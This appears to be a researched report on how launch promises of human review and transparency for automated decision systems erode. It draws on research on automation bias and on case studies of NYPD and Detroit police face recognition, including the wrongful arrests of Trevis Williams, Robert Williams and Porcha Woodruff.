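# What happens to promises of human review and transparency after automated systems are launched

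## What is promised at launch, and how to tell whether a promise has eroded

Automated decision systems are programs that score, sort, flag or match people and events so that an organisation can act on the result. Police forces use them to compare a photograph with a database of faces, or to detect gunshots in street noise. Welfare agencies use them to find claims that look fraudulent, and internet companies use them to block or remove content. All these systems make mistakes, which can lead to a wrongful arrest, a stopped benefit or a deleted account. Organisations therefore tend to launch them with assurances about how people will oversee the software.

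An oversight promise is a commitment, made at or near launch, that people will check, limit, disclose or evaluate what an automated system does. Many promise human review, in which a person examines the system's output and can reject it before it affects anyone. Others limit how the system is used. For example, a police department may say that it will treat a face match only as an investigative lead, which tells officers where to look but does not by itself justify an arrest. An organisation may also promise to publish figures on the system's use and errors, let an independent evaluator test it, or hear appeals. Appeals protect people less than prior review does, because the decision has already done its harm by the time anyone looks at it, and only people who know how to complain will get one.

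### The form of a promise

The same promise can have very different force depending on where it appears. In an invented example, a city housing office buys software that flags applications for emergency rent support it rates as probable fraud. The office promises that a caseworker will read every flagged application before anyone refuses it, and that the city will use the software for nothing else.

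If the housing director only makes this promise at a press conference, breaking it leads to embarrassment at most, and only if somebody notices. If the promise is also in the staff manual, it is an internal policy, and managers can discipline a caseworker who skips the reading, but they can also rewrite the manual without telling the public. A contract lets the city and the software company hold each other to the promise, though an applicant usually cannot enforce it. Under a local ordinance, the city council can demand reports and would have to vote in public to change the rule. The city cannot change a state statute, which may also give a regulator or the applicants themselves the power to enforce the promise. Applicants might also sue and obtain a court order or a settlement that a judge supervises, and they can then return to the judge if the office breaks the promise.

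*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) includes real examples of most of these forms. The company behind COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, encouraged staff in its documentation to override the score when their professional judgement differed. A Canadian government directive requires a human to make the final decision when the stakes are high. A Washington State statute requires "meaningful human review" of weighty decisions involving facial recognition. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing on the understanding that they kept their discretion. A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

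A promise is binding here when someone outside the operator can detect a breach and penalize the operator for it. Promises with a stronger legal form are often more binding, but not always. A modest contract with a right of audit and a penalty clause may be more binding than a statute that lets nobody outside the office see the files.

### Outcomes and baselines

What happens to a promise after launch can take several courses, and one promise may go through more than one of them.

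| Outcome | Meaning | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The organisation does what it promised | Caseworkers read every flagged file and reject the flags they find wrong |
| Never carried out | The promised check did not happen even at the start | The office never assigned anyone to read the files |
| Lapsed | People did the check at first, then stopped or did it more rarely | Caseworkers read every file in the first year and one in ten by the third |
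| Nominal review | A person signs off but rarely examines or changes the output | A caseworker confirms 200 flags in an hour |
| Circumvention | The body that the rule binds keeps it, while another unit, agency or company does what it forbids | Caseworkers read every file, but the city's debt collectors take the raw flags and act on them |
| Scope growth | The system reaches uses, people or places that the launch promise excluded | The city runs the software on applications for school meals |
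| Withdrawal | Someone with authority formally repeals, replaces or removes the promise | The council repeals the ordinance |

A promise has eroded only if practice used to be better. To show this, an investigator needs a baseline record of what people did early on and a later record of the same thing to compare it with. Suppose an auditor visits the housing office in its third year and finds nobody reading the flagged files. This proves a breach but not erosion, because the auditor cannot yet tell whether staff stopped reading the files or never started.

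The remedy depends on whether a check never happened or lapsed later. If it never happened, the office launched the system without the staff, budget or procedure for what it announced, and an inspection on the first day would have exposed the gap. A check that lapsed worked at first, so the cause must have come later, such as a growing caseload or a manager's departure, and a first-day inspection would have found no problem.

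Nominal review is harder to establish than either, because the paperwork looks perfect. Investigators often check the rate at which reviewers overrule the machine, and according to European guidance that Green cites, near-constant agreement is a sign that a decision is automated in substance. But if caseworkers overturned 20 of 200 flags in the first year and two of 200 in the third, they may have stopped checking, or the software may have improved. To find out which, someone has to recheck a sample of the files independently or plant known errors among them.

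### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green, of the University of Michigan, asked what governments demand of the people who oversee algorithms and whether people can meet those demands. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed references in academic and news articles. He also gathered manuals, policies and court rulings on two disputed kinds of American tool: risk scores in criminal justice, and a screening tool that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. He kept the 41 documents that gave some official mandate or guidance on human oversight, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance and ten were about the disputed tools.

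Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" on its own, as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the output, understand how the system produced it and weigh other information alongside it.

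Green found that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms well, which research mostly doesn't support. Organizations can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them. People in many offices do have discretion, but they tend to use it badly. Police in London judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

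He also finds that promising human oversight benefits the organisation that makes the promise. Oversight sounds reassuring, so the promise helps an agency adopt a tool that might otherwise meet resistance, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of its algorithm for sorting job seekers while telling critics it was only a second opinion.

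Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before launch, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be part of the decision, given how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. It would also have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that the planned reviewers can do their job, and to plan how to monitor them after launch. The agency would publish this report and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved it.

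Green's survey offers limited evidence about erosion, because he compared the wording of policies with research on human judgement and did not audit whether the offices carried out the reviews they had promised. His evidence is also mixed, since he cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. Part of his case would still hold if human review worked better, because more attentive reviewers would not resolve the objection that a system expands surveillance.

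### Automation bias and the pressures on reviewers

The main psychological obstacle to human review is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its wrong advice despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the second kind of error. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI system was simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to a clinic.

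Real systems may err much less often than that one, which makes the reviewer's task harder in a different way. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, which baggage screeners and radiologists do in their work. When targets became rare, people could still tell a target from clutter about as well as before, but they required far more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), so they missed more. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Feedback after every trial enlarged the shift in how much evidence people required, probably because almost all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

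Matching faces with a system's help is closer to checking a machine's verdict than searching an image is. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed people 160 pairs of photographs, of which only 10% showed two different people. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with the output of a face recognition system that was always right. The output improved accuracy, but within the first quarter of the trials the 56 people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more likely to answer "match", even in their unaided judgements. The 54 who saw a similarity score shifted much less.

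The effect of rarity is not settled, though. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, varied the share of mismatched faces (50%, 10% or 5%) for 78 participants and found no significant change in accuracy, only a similar lean towards "match". Wrong advice did more harm in another of their experiments, with 94 participants. People did better with the AI's help overall, but when its advice was wrong they did worse than people who had no advice. The AI gave wrong advice on only 14 face pairs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

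A run of good results also wears down attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short computer programs, some with a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, but the drop suggests that a visible failure keeps reviewers alert only briefly. Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier work had fared, although practice may account for some of the gain.

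These sessions lasted hours at most, but a promise of review has to hold for years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article that draws on his own research, Spatola (2026) argues that people come to rely on tools that give direct answers, and then miss even obvious errors. There is little field evidence on change over time, and not all of it shows growing reliance. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

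Caseload is the pressure that managers control most directly. A caseworker who can spend 20 minutes on each of 20 flagged files a day has only two minutes for each if the number rises to 200. The nearest experimental evidence comes from pathology. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did make it more severe, as participants leaned further towards erroneous AI output. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people also corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

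People who disagree with a machine can also put themselves at risk. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept an AI recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it. Some of that gap must reflect the departure from standard care, so a more informative comparison is between two doctors who both gave a nonstandard dose, one on the AI's advice and one against it. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the doctor who followed the AI 5.16 and the doctor who went against it 4.74. German doctors showed the same preference, but the German public's ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

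Working doctors are divided on whether this risk is real. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 32.3% worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. But *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that radiologists in Britain's National Health Service, interviewed before and after an AI tool was introduced, were at first wary of contradicting it but soon grew comfortable doing so.

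### Where human review works

Several results suggest that human reviewers can resist wrong advice from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in only 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, was more common, at about 45% in both groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a 2025 review, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their ordinary work.

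The best evidence from a public agency is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in an American county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions but did not follow it mechanically. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% relative to the control group. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, though no arm of the trial tested the algorithm by itself. The tool's developer helps to lead the research programme that produced the study.

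The social workers had two advantages over the face matchers. They knew the details of the new allegation, which the score did not cover because it was built on past records, and they debated each case in a group. A person who sees the same two photographs that were given to the machine has less to add. The value of a promise of human review may therefore depend on whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks. Few launch statements mention this.

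### The selection problem

Much of what is known about broken promises comes from people who investigated after something had gone wrong, such as a reporter who met a wrongly arrested man, a lawyer with a client, or an auditor following up complaints. They have no reason to look into a housing office whose caseworkers have read every flagged file for ten years, so a collection of case histories will contain too many failures. It can show how a promise was broken and who found out, but not how often promises are broken.

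The same bias can affect both the survey of documents and the experiments. Ten of the 41 documents in Green's survey came from his search for material on tools that were already notorious. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report more extreme effects, which is consistent with journals being less likely to publish unremarkable results.

A lack of reported failures also does not prove that an office has kept its promise. Someone who is wrongfully arrested may learn what caused the arrest, but an applicant whom the housing office refused after two seconds of nominal review will probably never know that the promise existed. Case histories therefore omit some failures as well as the successes, and nobody can tell from them alone which omitted group is larger. Surveys of organisations selected before anyone knows how they behave come closer to an answer.

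## New York police: the second look and supervisor's approval for face searches

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used face recognition since 2011. Under its published rules, a detective should receive a match only after a trained examiner has selected it, other examiners have reviewed the choice and a supervisor has approved it. The department cites these checks in response to the objection that the software misidentifies some groups more often than others.

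### The published procedure

The current rules are in the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy dated 4 February 2026. A search begins when a detective has a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, which the department calls a probe image. The detective submits it with a case or complaint number to one of the department's facial recognition investigators, or examiners for short. The examiner first confirms that the request fits one of six permitted purposes:

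- identifying someone whom police have reason to believe has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime
- identifying a missing person, a victim or a witness
- identifying a dead person
- identifying someone who is incapacitated or otherwise cannot identify themselves
- identifying a person under arrest who has no valid identification or seems to be using a false one
- averting an imminent threat to health or public safety, such as a terrorist plot

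The examiner then chooses the most suitable image and runs the software, which compares it with a collection of arrest and parole photographs that excludes those from sealed arrests. Staff may crop, rotate or brighten this probe image, but may not change it in a way that affects the features the software measures. The software returns a pool of possible candidates. The policy does not specify how large the pool is or how closely a face must resemble the probe image to be included.

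Human review starts with the examiner comparing each candidate with the probe image feature by feature, including the eyes, ears, nose, mouth, hairline, scars and tattoos. If one of them looks like the same person, other examiners review the choice, and then a supervisor approves or refuses it. When the reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells them to keep working. If no candidate passes review, the detective receives a report of negative results. Otherwise the examiner attaches a "possible match report" to the case file, with a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a search warrant. The detective still has to do a background check and find other evidence.

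A stricter rule covers photographs from outside the collection. Police may search them only in a specific case, for a stated reason, and only if the Chief of Department, the Chief of Detectives, and the Deputy Commissioner of Intelligence and Counterterrorism all approve. The deputy commissioner therefore cannot approve a search alone, which matters because intelligence staff run face searches themselves. The same three officials decide whether police may use the technology in situations not foreseen in the policy. The department does not ask a court's permission for any search.

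The written procedure is demanding, but it has weak points. The policy does not require peer reviewers to judge a candidate before they learn what their colleague concluded, and they work from the same photographs as the software. The department also has not committed to publishing how often reviewers reject a candidate, one of the figures an outsider would need to tell whether the review is real or nominal.

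The department also enforces the policy itself. Supervisors must inspect areas with police computers at least once a shift, and either the local command or the Internal Affairs Bureau investigates alleged misuse. Employees who break the rules face administrative and possibly criminal penalties, but the policy gives nobody outside the department a way to impose them.

### How the promises accumulated

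The department used face recognition for almost a decade before it published a policy, according to Forensic Magazine's *NYPD Publishes First Facial Recognition Policy Amid Clearview AI Controversy*. Much of what the public knows about those years comes from people who forced the department to release records. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University's law school, waited more than two years to get 3,700 pages through a lawsuit. FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech* reports that the department first told her that all the records were exempt from disclosure, and then that it had none. She found that staff edited photographs before searching and once submitted a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson in place of a grainy image of the suspect. The department replied that its searches had helped identify murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people.

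Records from another dispute show that officers had already been breaking the department's rule that only its dedicated face recognition team could run searches. Clearview AI, a start-up that had collected more than three billion images from social media and other sites, offered its app free to the department and to individual officers in 2018 and 2019. Officials said that they had no relationship with the company, "formally or informally", but emails from October 2018 to February 2020 showed a long and close one, according to an *MIT Technology Review* analysis reported in Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency*. BuzzFeed News put the number of searches at 11,000. Many of the officers who used the app worked outside the face recognition team.

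The department turned Clearview down in March 2019, but some officers kept using it, according to an account published by the Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer. The department later barred everyone from using face recognition software except the Facial Identification Section, which handles detectives' requests, and the Intelligence Bureau, whose exemption became important in 2025.

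The department first published a policy in March 2020, two months after *The New York Times* brought Clearview to wide attention. The policy listed permitted uses, some of which remain almost word for word in the 2026 version. Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban* reported that the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, responded by calling for a statewide ban.

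| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Police begin using face recognition without a published policy | None |
| March 2020 | A list of permitted uses | Published internal policy |
| 2020 | A published policy for every surveillance technology, and yearly audits | City law (the POST Act) |
| April 2021 | A fuller face recognition policy, including a description of human review | Policy that the city law requires |
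| October 2023 | An update to reflect "current policies and functions" | Addendum to the policy |
| November 2023 | A new passage on improvements in the software's accuracy | Addendum to the policy |
| 2025 | Amendments to the POST Act | City law (Local Law 56) |
| February 2026 | A revision to comply with those amendments | Policy that the city law requires |

The policy's revision log contains little information about how the safeguards have changed. The October 2023 entry mentions only current practice and minor syntax edits, and the February 2026 entry gives only the legal reason for the revision. Neither identifies any change to peer review, supervisors' approval or the rule on outside photographs. To learn whether a safeguard became stronger or weaker, a reader has to find the old version and compare the two line by line.

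The log gives more detail about the draft of the 2021 policy. In that draft, the department stated that its face recognition software did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. Members of the public objected that the industry has no standard definitions of those terms, so the department removed the statement. It also added a passage on human review of candidate matches. The NYPD posted the revised policy, *Facial Recognition* (2021), on 11 April of that year.

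### The POST Act and its audits

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, or POST Act, which the City Council passed in 2020, made previously voluntary disclosure a legal duty. It covers equipment and software that can collect or process audio, video, location, biometric or similar information. That includes drones, licence plate readers and gunshot sensors. For each technology, the police must publish a policy on ten subjects, including what the technology can do, who may use it, whether police need a court's permission, how long they keep the data and which outside agencies can see it.

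The Act also provides for an annual audit by the Inspector General for the NYPD, whose office is part of the city's Department of Investigation, not the police department. But unlike the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the Act does not require the police to ask permission before they buy or use a technology.

The inspector general's first audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), appeared in November 2022. It concluded that the face recognition policy largely complied with the Act but "provides minimal information" about how police used the technology, as quoted in Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The auditors thought the new policies mostly repeated existing ones, and they criticised the department for grouping related tools in a way that limited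 public oversight.

A later audit examined the department's drones and found a wider gap between policy and practice. The published policy made one specialist unit responsible for operating and supervising every flight, but amNewYork reported that several other units, including the Transit Bureau and the Counterterrorism Division, had their own drone programmes. The inspector general concluded that the policy was incomplete and inaccurate.

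At a Council hearing in February 2025, Council Member Tiffany Cabán pressed Deputy Commissioner Gerber on whether the police had broken their own rules on surveillance technology. Gerber answered that the department took its policies seriously but had not always followed them perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). Cabán also complained that the department's face recognition web page was out of date.

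Kim (2025) reported in *NYC Council Seeks to Tighten Oversight of NYPD Surveillance Technologies* that by April the Council was trying to strengthen the Act. The police cite Local Law 56, a 2025 amendment to the Act, as the reason for their 2026 revision. By September, Council members were drafting further changes.

### The arrest of Trevis Williams

On 10 February 2025 a man exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. The detective sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which found no match, and she recorded that in her notes. A few hours later she wrote that she was uploading a possible match from the same section, but the department's electronic case records show that it came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division. The Legal Aid Society, whose lawyers represented the man police later arrested, described this sequence in a letter to the inspector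 general, *NYPD POST Act Violations* (2025).

The possible match was Trevis Williams. Investigators put his photograph in an array, the victim picked it out, and police arrested him in April. She had described a man about five feet six inches tall, but Williams is six feet two and was in a different borough at the time of the crime. He and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair and braids, according to Hell Gate's *Lawyers and Advocates Are Demanding an Investigation Into the NYPD's Use*. Williams spent two days in jail. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, says that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. They dropped the charges in July.

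The department responded that it "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology", according to ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*. Williams's arrest is compatible with that statement, because the detective also had the victim's identification of him. But the identification was weak evidence. Face recognition software searches a large collection of photos for the people who look most like the offender, so a witness who then sees one of them in a photo array may pick him because of the same resemblance.

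The published policy requires "corroborating evidence" but does not define it, so a detective can rely on a photo array. Detroit's police accepted limits on this practice in a court settlement. New York detectives could also have made more independent checks. If they had compared Williams's height with the victim's description, or asked where he had been that day, they would have had good reason to doubt the match.

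It is less clear why one unit found a match when the other had not. The Legal Aid Society alleges that the Special Activities Unit searches photographs outside the approved collection, but Hell Gate describes the picture of Williams as a mug shot, which could have been in the approved collection if it was unsealed. The intelligence unit might also have used different software or another frame of the video, or its examiner might have accepted a resemblance that the Facial Identification Section had rejected. Whatever the reason, the first unit's negative result did not protect Williams, because the detective got a match from the other unit. The 2026 policy names neither unit and has no rule for cases where one finds nothing and the other finds a match.

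The Legal Aid Society counts seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the past five years, including Williams's. The count covers only cases its own lawyers have seen, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for the whole city.

### The fire marshal's search

In another case, in 2024, police arrested Zuhdi Ahmed, a 21-year-old pre-medical student at the City University of New York, on a charge that became a misdemeanour count of aggravated harassment. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reports that the photographs that identified him came from his high school formal, a school play and his graduation. None was an arrest or parole photograph. A city fire marshal had run the search for a police detective with Clearview AI, which the police department's own rules did not allow.

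Jerome Greco, who directs digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society, told the Council about the search at the hearing in February 2025. He also criticised the manipulation of photographs before searches, which Garvie had raised years earlier (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society*, 2025). Judge Valentina Morales of the criminal court dismissed the case against Ahmed. She described the detective's emails with the fire department in her ruling, which put the details of the search on the public record.

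This is circumvention as the previous section defines it. The limit on outside photographs applies to police employees, and a fire marshal is not one. The 2026 policy covers searches outside agencies ask the police to run but does not mention searches an outside agency runs for a detective. A stronger rule would forbid officers from requesting or using a search they could not lawfully run themselves.

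The judge's decision ended the prosecution, a real setback for the police and prosecutors. But it depended on a defence team that had obtained the emails and understood them. A defendant who pleaded guilty early, or whose lawyer never asked how police had identified them, would not have had that protection.

In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025) wrote to Jeanene Barrett, then the inspector general, about both cases and asked for an investigation. It argued that the police were getting around their own limits by using a covert intelligence unit and other city agencies. The Department of Investigation said it was reviewing the letter, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*.

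### The review of November 2026

The inspector general's office published its review on 17 November 2026, almost 15 months after the letter. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the review found that the police largely complied with the POST Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. Nadia Shihata, the commissioner of investigation, said there was "room for the NYPD to strengthen transparency and control" of the technology. The police department said it was reviewing the report. The Legal Aid Society said the findings confirmed its concerns.

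CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, repeats figures from the trade publication Biometric Update. The Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 face analyses in 2025. In the Intelligence Division, about a third of searches went without the supervisor's review that the policy requires. That share does not apply to the Facial Identification Section's analyses.

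The finding concerns the division that supplied the match for Williams, and it undermines the department's response to concerns about accuracy. In its 2026 policy, the department acknowledges that some studies have found face recognition less accurate for African Americans, Asian Americans and women. It responds that the software has improved and that several people analyse every candidate before an investigator hears of it, and concludes that its safeguards "effectively" mitigate any risk. But one of the reviews it relies on was missing for a third of the Intelligence Division's searches.

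Without a comparable figure for an earlier year, the finding cannot show whether reviews lapsed or were never complete. The inspector general also found gaps in record keeping, so supervisors may have looked at some of these searches without recording it. Some of the reviews in the remaining two thirds may have been nominal.

The reviewers also found that police made nearly 100 approved requests to US Customs and Border Protection to search photograph collections beyond their own. These searches were within the rules if the approvals followed the policy. But they show that police regularly use the exception for "a specific case", which readers could not have known from the policy.

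The police could largely comply with the law while omitting a third of one division's reviews because the Act requires the department to publish its rules on the listed subjects, while the requirement that a supervisor approve each match comes from the department's own policy. A skipped review breaks that policy but does not by itself breach the duty to publish. The auditors can report breaches of policy, as they did here, but the police decide the penalties.

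### The watchdog's staff

The office that found these gaps started in 2014 with a budget for 43 posts. Its staff peaked at 37 in 2017 and had fallen to about 10 by 2026. These figures come from Hoodline's *Mamdani's NYPD Watchdog Runs On Fumes As Oversight Office Shrivels* (2026), which drew on a letter from the city's comptroller and reporting by the news site Streetsblog. In May 2026 the Department of Investigation had money to hire only two more people, which would still have left the office with roughly one investigator for every 2,400 police officers.

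The inspector general's office also lacked a permanent head. Barrett, who had received the Legal Aid Society's letter, left in December 2025, and an acting inspector general was in charge the following April. The Department of Investigation said it had to wait for its own new commissioner before appointing a successor, Sussman (2026) reported in *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight*. Sussman also questioned whether Mayor Zohran Mamdani was keeping a campaign commitment to strengthen police oversight. A spokesman answered that the mayor "never made a campaign promise" about the inspector general's office.

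The shortage probably matters more for face searches than for some of the office's other work. Auditors can check a published policy against the ten subjects in the Act fairly quickly, but they have to obtain and read the records of individual searches to find out whether supervisors reviewed them. A useful test of whether this review has eroded would require repeating that work every year or two. The November review shows that a small office can still produce such a finding, though an unknown number of other technologies went unexamined in the meantime.

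In October 2026 Mamdani ordered changes to police discipline and transparency, including a plan to add staff at the department's "oversight agency" (Donaldson, 2026, *Mamdani orders NYPD to review use-of-force practices, increase transparency*). That agency may be the Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against individual officers, since another aim was to make it harder for officers to avoid misconduct charges. If so, the plan would not help the inspector general's office.

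More staff would let the inspector general find more breaches, but the office can only recommend remedies. It made 275 recommendations to the police between 2015 and the end of 2025, according to its annual report, OIG-NYPD (2026). By the spring of 2026, the department had fully implemented 159, partly implemented or accepted in principle another 53, and rejected 47.

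## Detroit police: a face recognition policy that a court can enforce

Detroit's police policy, like New York's, requires several people to check a face match before a detective receives it, and allows the detective to treat it only as a lead. Detroit's policy failed to prevent a wrongful arrest in 2023. In 2024, the city settled a lawsuit over another, earlier arrest by accepting stricter rules, which a federal judge can enforce until June 2028.

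### Two years without a policy

In 2017 the department signed a three-year, $1 million contract with DataWorks Plus for face recognition software. The software was for Project Green Light, in which petrol stations and other businesses send live video to a police control room, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police adding facial recognition to video crime monitoring program*. The log of face recognition requests begins in February 2017, but the department had no policy on the technology then. It sent a first draft to the Board of Police Commissioners, its civilian oversight body, in January 2019, according to Hicks and White's (2019) memorandum to the board, *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition*.

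Residents asked the board to ban the technology and warned that it would lead to false arrests. The commissioners and Mayor Mike Duggan defended it and said that police would not abuse it, Metro Times reported. In September 2019 the board approved a revised policy without hearing from the public before the vote. The board's chair, Lisa Carter, said the policy gave the department "clear direction and lines of authority", according to Security Today's *Board Approves Detroit Police's Limited Use of Facial Recognition Software* (2019).

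The policy, *Facial Recognition* (2019), took effect on 19 September. It allowed searches only of still images, and only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. An examiner who found a likely match needed written agreement from a second examiner and a supervisor. The report to the detective had to carry a warning that the match was an investigative lead and not a positive identification. The department had to report its searches to the board every week. The penalty for misuse was dismissal. Detectives also had to continue with "a thorough and comprehensive investigation", but the policy did not define one and had no rule about lineups.

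Some early requests do not seem to fit these limits. Police submitted 115 requests in 2020, and 107 concerned aggravated assault, robbery or murder, according to board report figures cited by BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The other eight included arson, kidnapping, threats against police and damage to property, none of which is on the policy's list. Those cases may also have involved a listed crime, or examiners may have refused the requests.

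### Three arrests and the dates of the rules

Three people, all of them Black, are publicly known to have been falsely matched in Detroit. Press reports and the department have given conflicting accounts of which arrests came after the policy. Court records and the policy's effective date settle most of these conflicts.

| Person | Suspected crime | Date of arrest | Policy in force at the search? | Policy in force at the arrest? |
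|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | Snatching a phone, May 2019 | 31 July 2019 | No | No |
| Robert Williams | Shoplifting watches, October 2018 | 9 January 2020 | No | Yes |
| Porcha Woodruff | Carjacking, January 2023 | 16 February 2023 | Yes | Yes |

The dates in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* show that police arrested Oliver seven weeks before the first policy took effect, so Metro Times was wrong to report that he, like Woodruff, was arrested under newer policies. The policy requiring three sign-offs had been in force for almost four months when police arrested Williams. But in a 2024 statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, the department said that only general policies had guided the officers who arrested him, and that it created the specific policy with three sign-offs afterwards.

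Oliver's arrest therefore broke no face recognition policy, although it came after officials began giving assurances. In Williams's case, police ran the search before the policy existed. The policy would have barred that search, because shoplifting is not on its list of permitted crimes, but it did not stop officers from later making an arrest that began with the old match. Woodruff's case is the only one that tests the whole procedure, from search to arrest.

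### How a lineup made a match look like evidence

The search that led to Williams began with a blurry still from a camera in a Shinola shop. The Michigan State Police ran the still through face recognition software for Detroit, which returned an expired driving licence photo of him, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. A Detroit detective then put his newer licence photo in a lineup of six photos and arranged for a security consultant for the shop to view it.

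The consultant who picked Williams from the lineup had not been in the shop on the day of the theft. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that she had only watched the same footage and that police had told her the lead came from face recognition. It also alleges that she had a still from the video in front of her as she chose, while the detective stood three or four feet behind the officer running the lineup. She had only repeated the software's comparison with the same poor image, though her choice looked like an eyewitness identification. According to the complaint, the detective left all this out of his warrant request. Williams spent about 30 hours in jail for a theft that took place while he was driving home from work outside Detroit. The city settled without admitting liability.

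Woodruff's case is more troubling for the policy because the witness had met the offender and the department carried out the review it had promised. Judge Judith Levy described the events in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). A man had spent several hours with a woman before her companion took his car at gunpoint. Police ran a face recognition search on footage of a woman who later returned his phone to a petrol station, and the search produced 73 candidates. An examiner chose one, a second analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it.

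The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a photo lineup. A police captain approved the request for an arrest warrant, a prosecutor authorised the warrant and a magistrate signed it. By then, six people had each approved a step that pointed to her. When the detective finally saw Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, she realised at once that Woodruff was not the woman in the video. The detective tried to have the warrant dismissed that day but could not reach the prosecutor. Woodruff was released that evening, but the charges remained in place until 7 March.

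Police had a better lead before the lineup. The victim had told them the woman was called Trinidad. When they showed her picture to the man they caught driving the stolen car, he gave the same name and said she was his Facebook friend.

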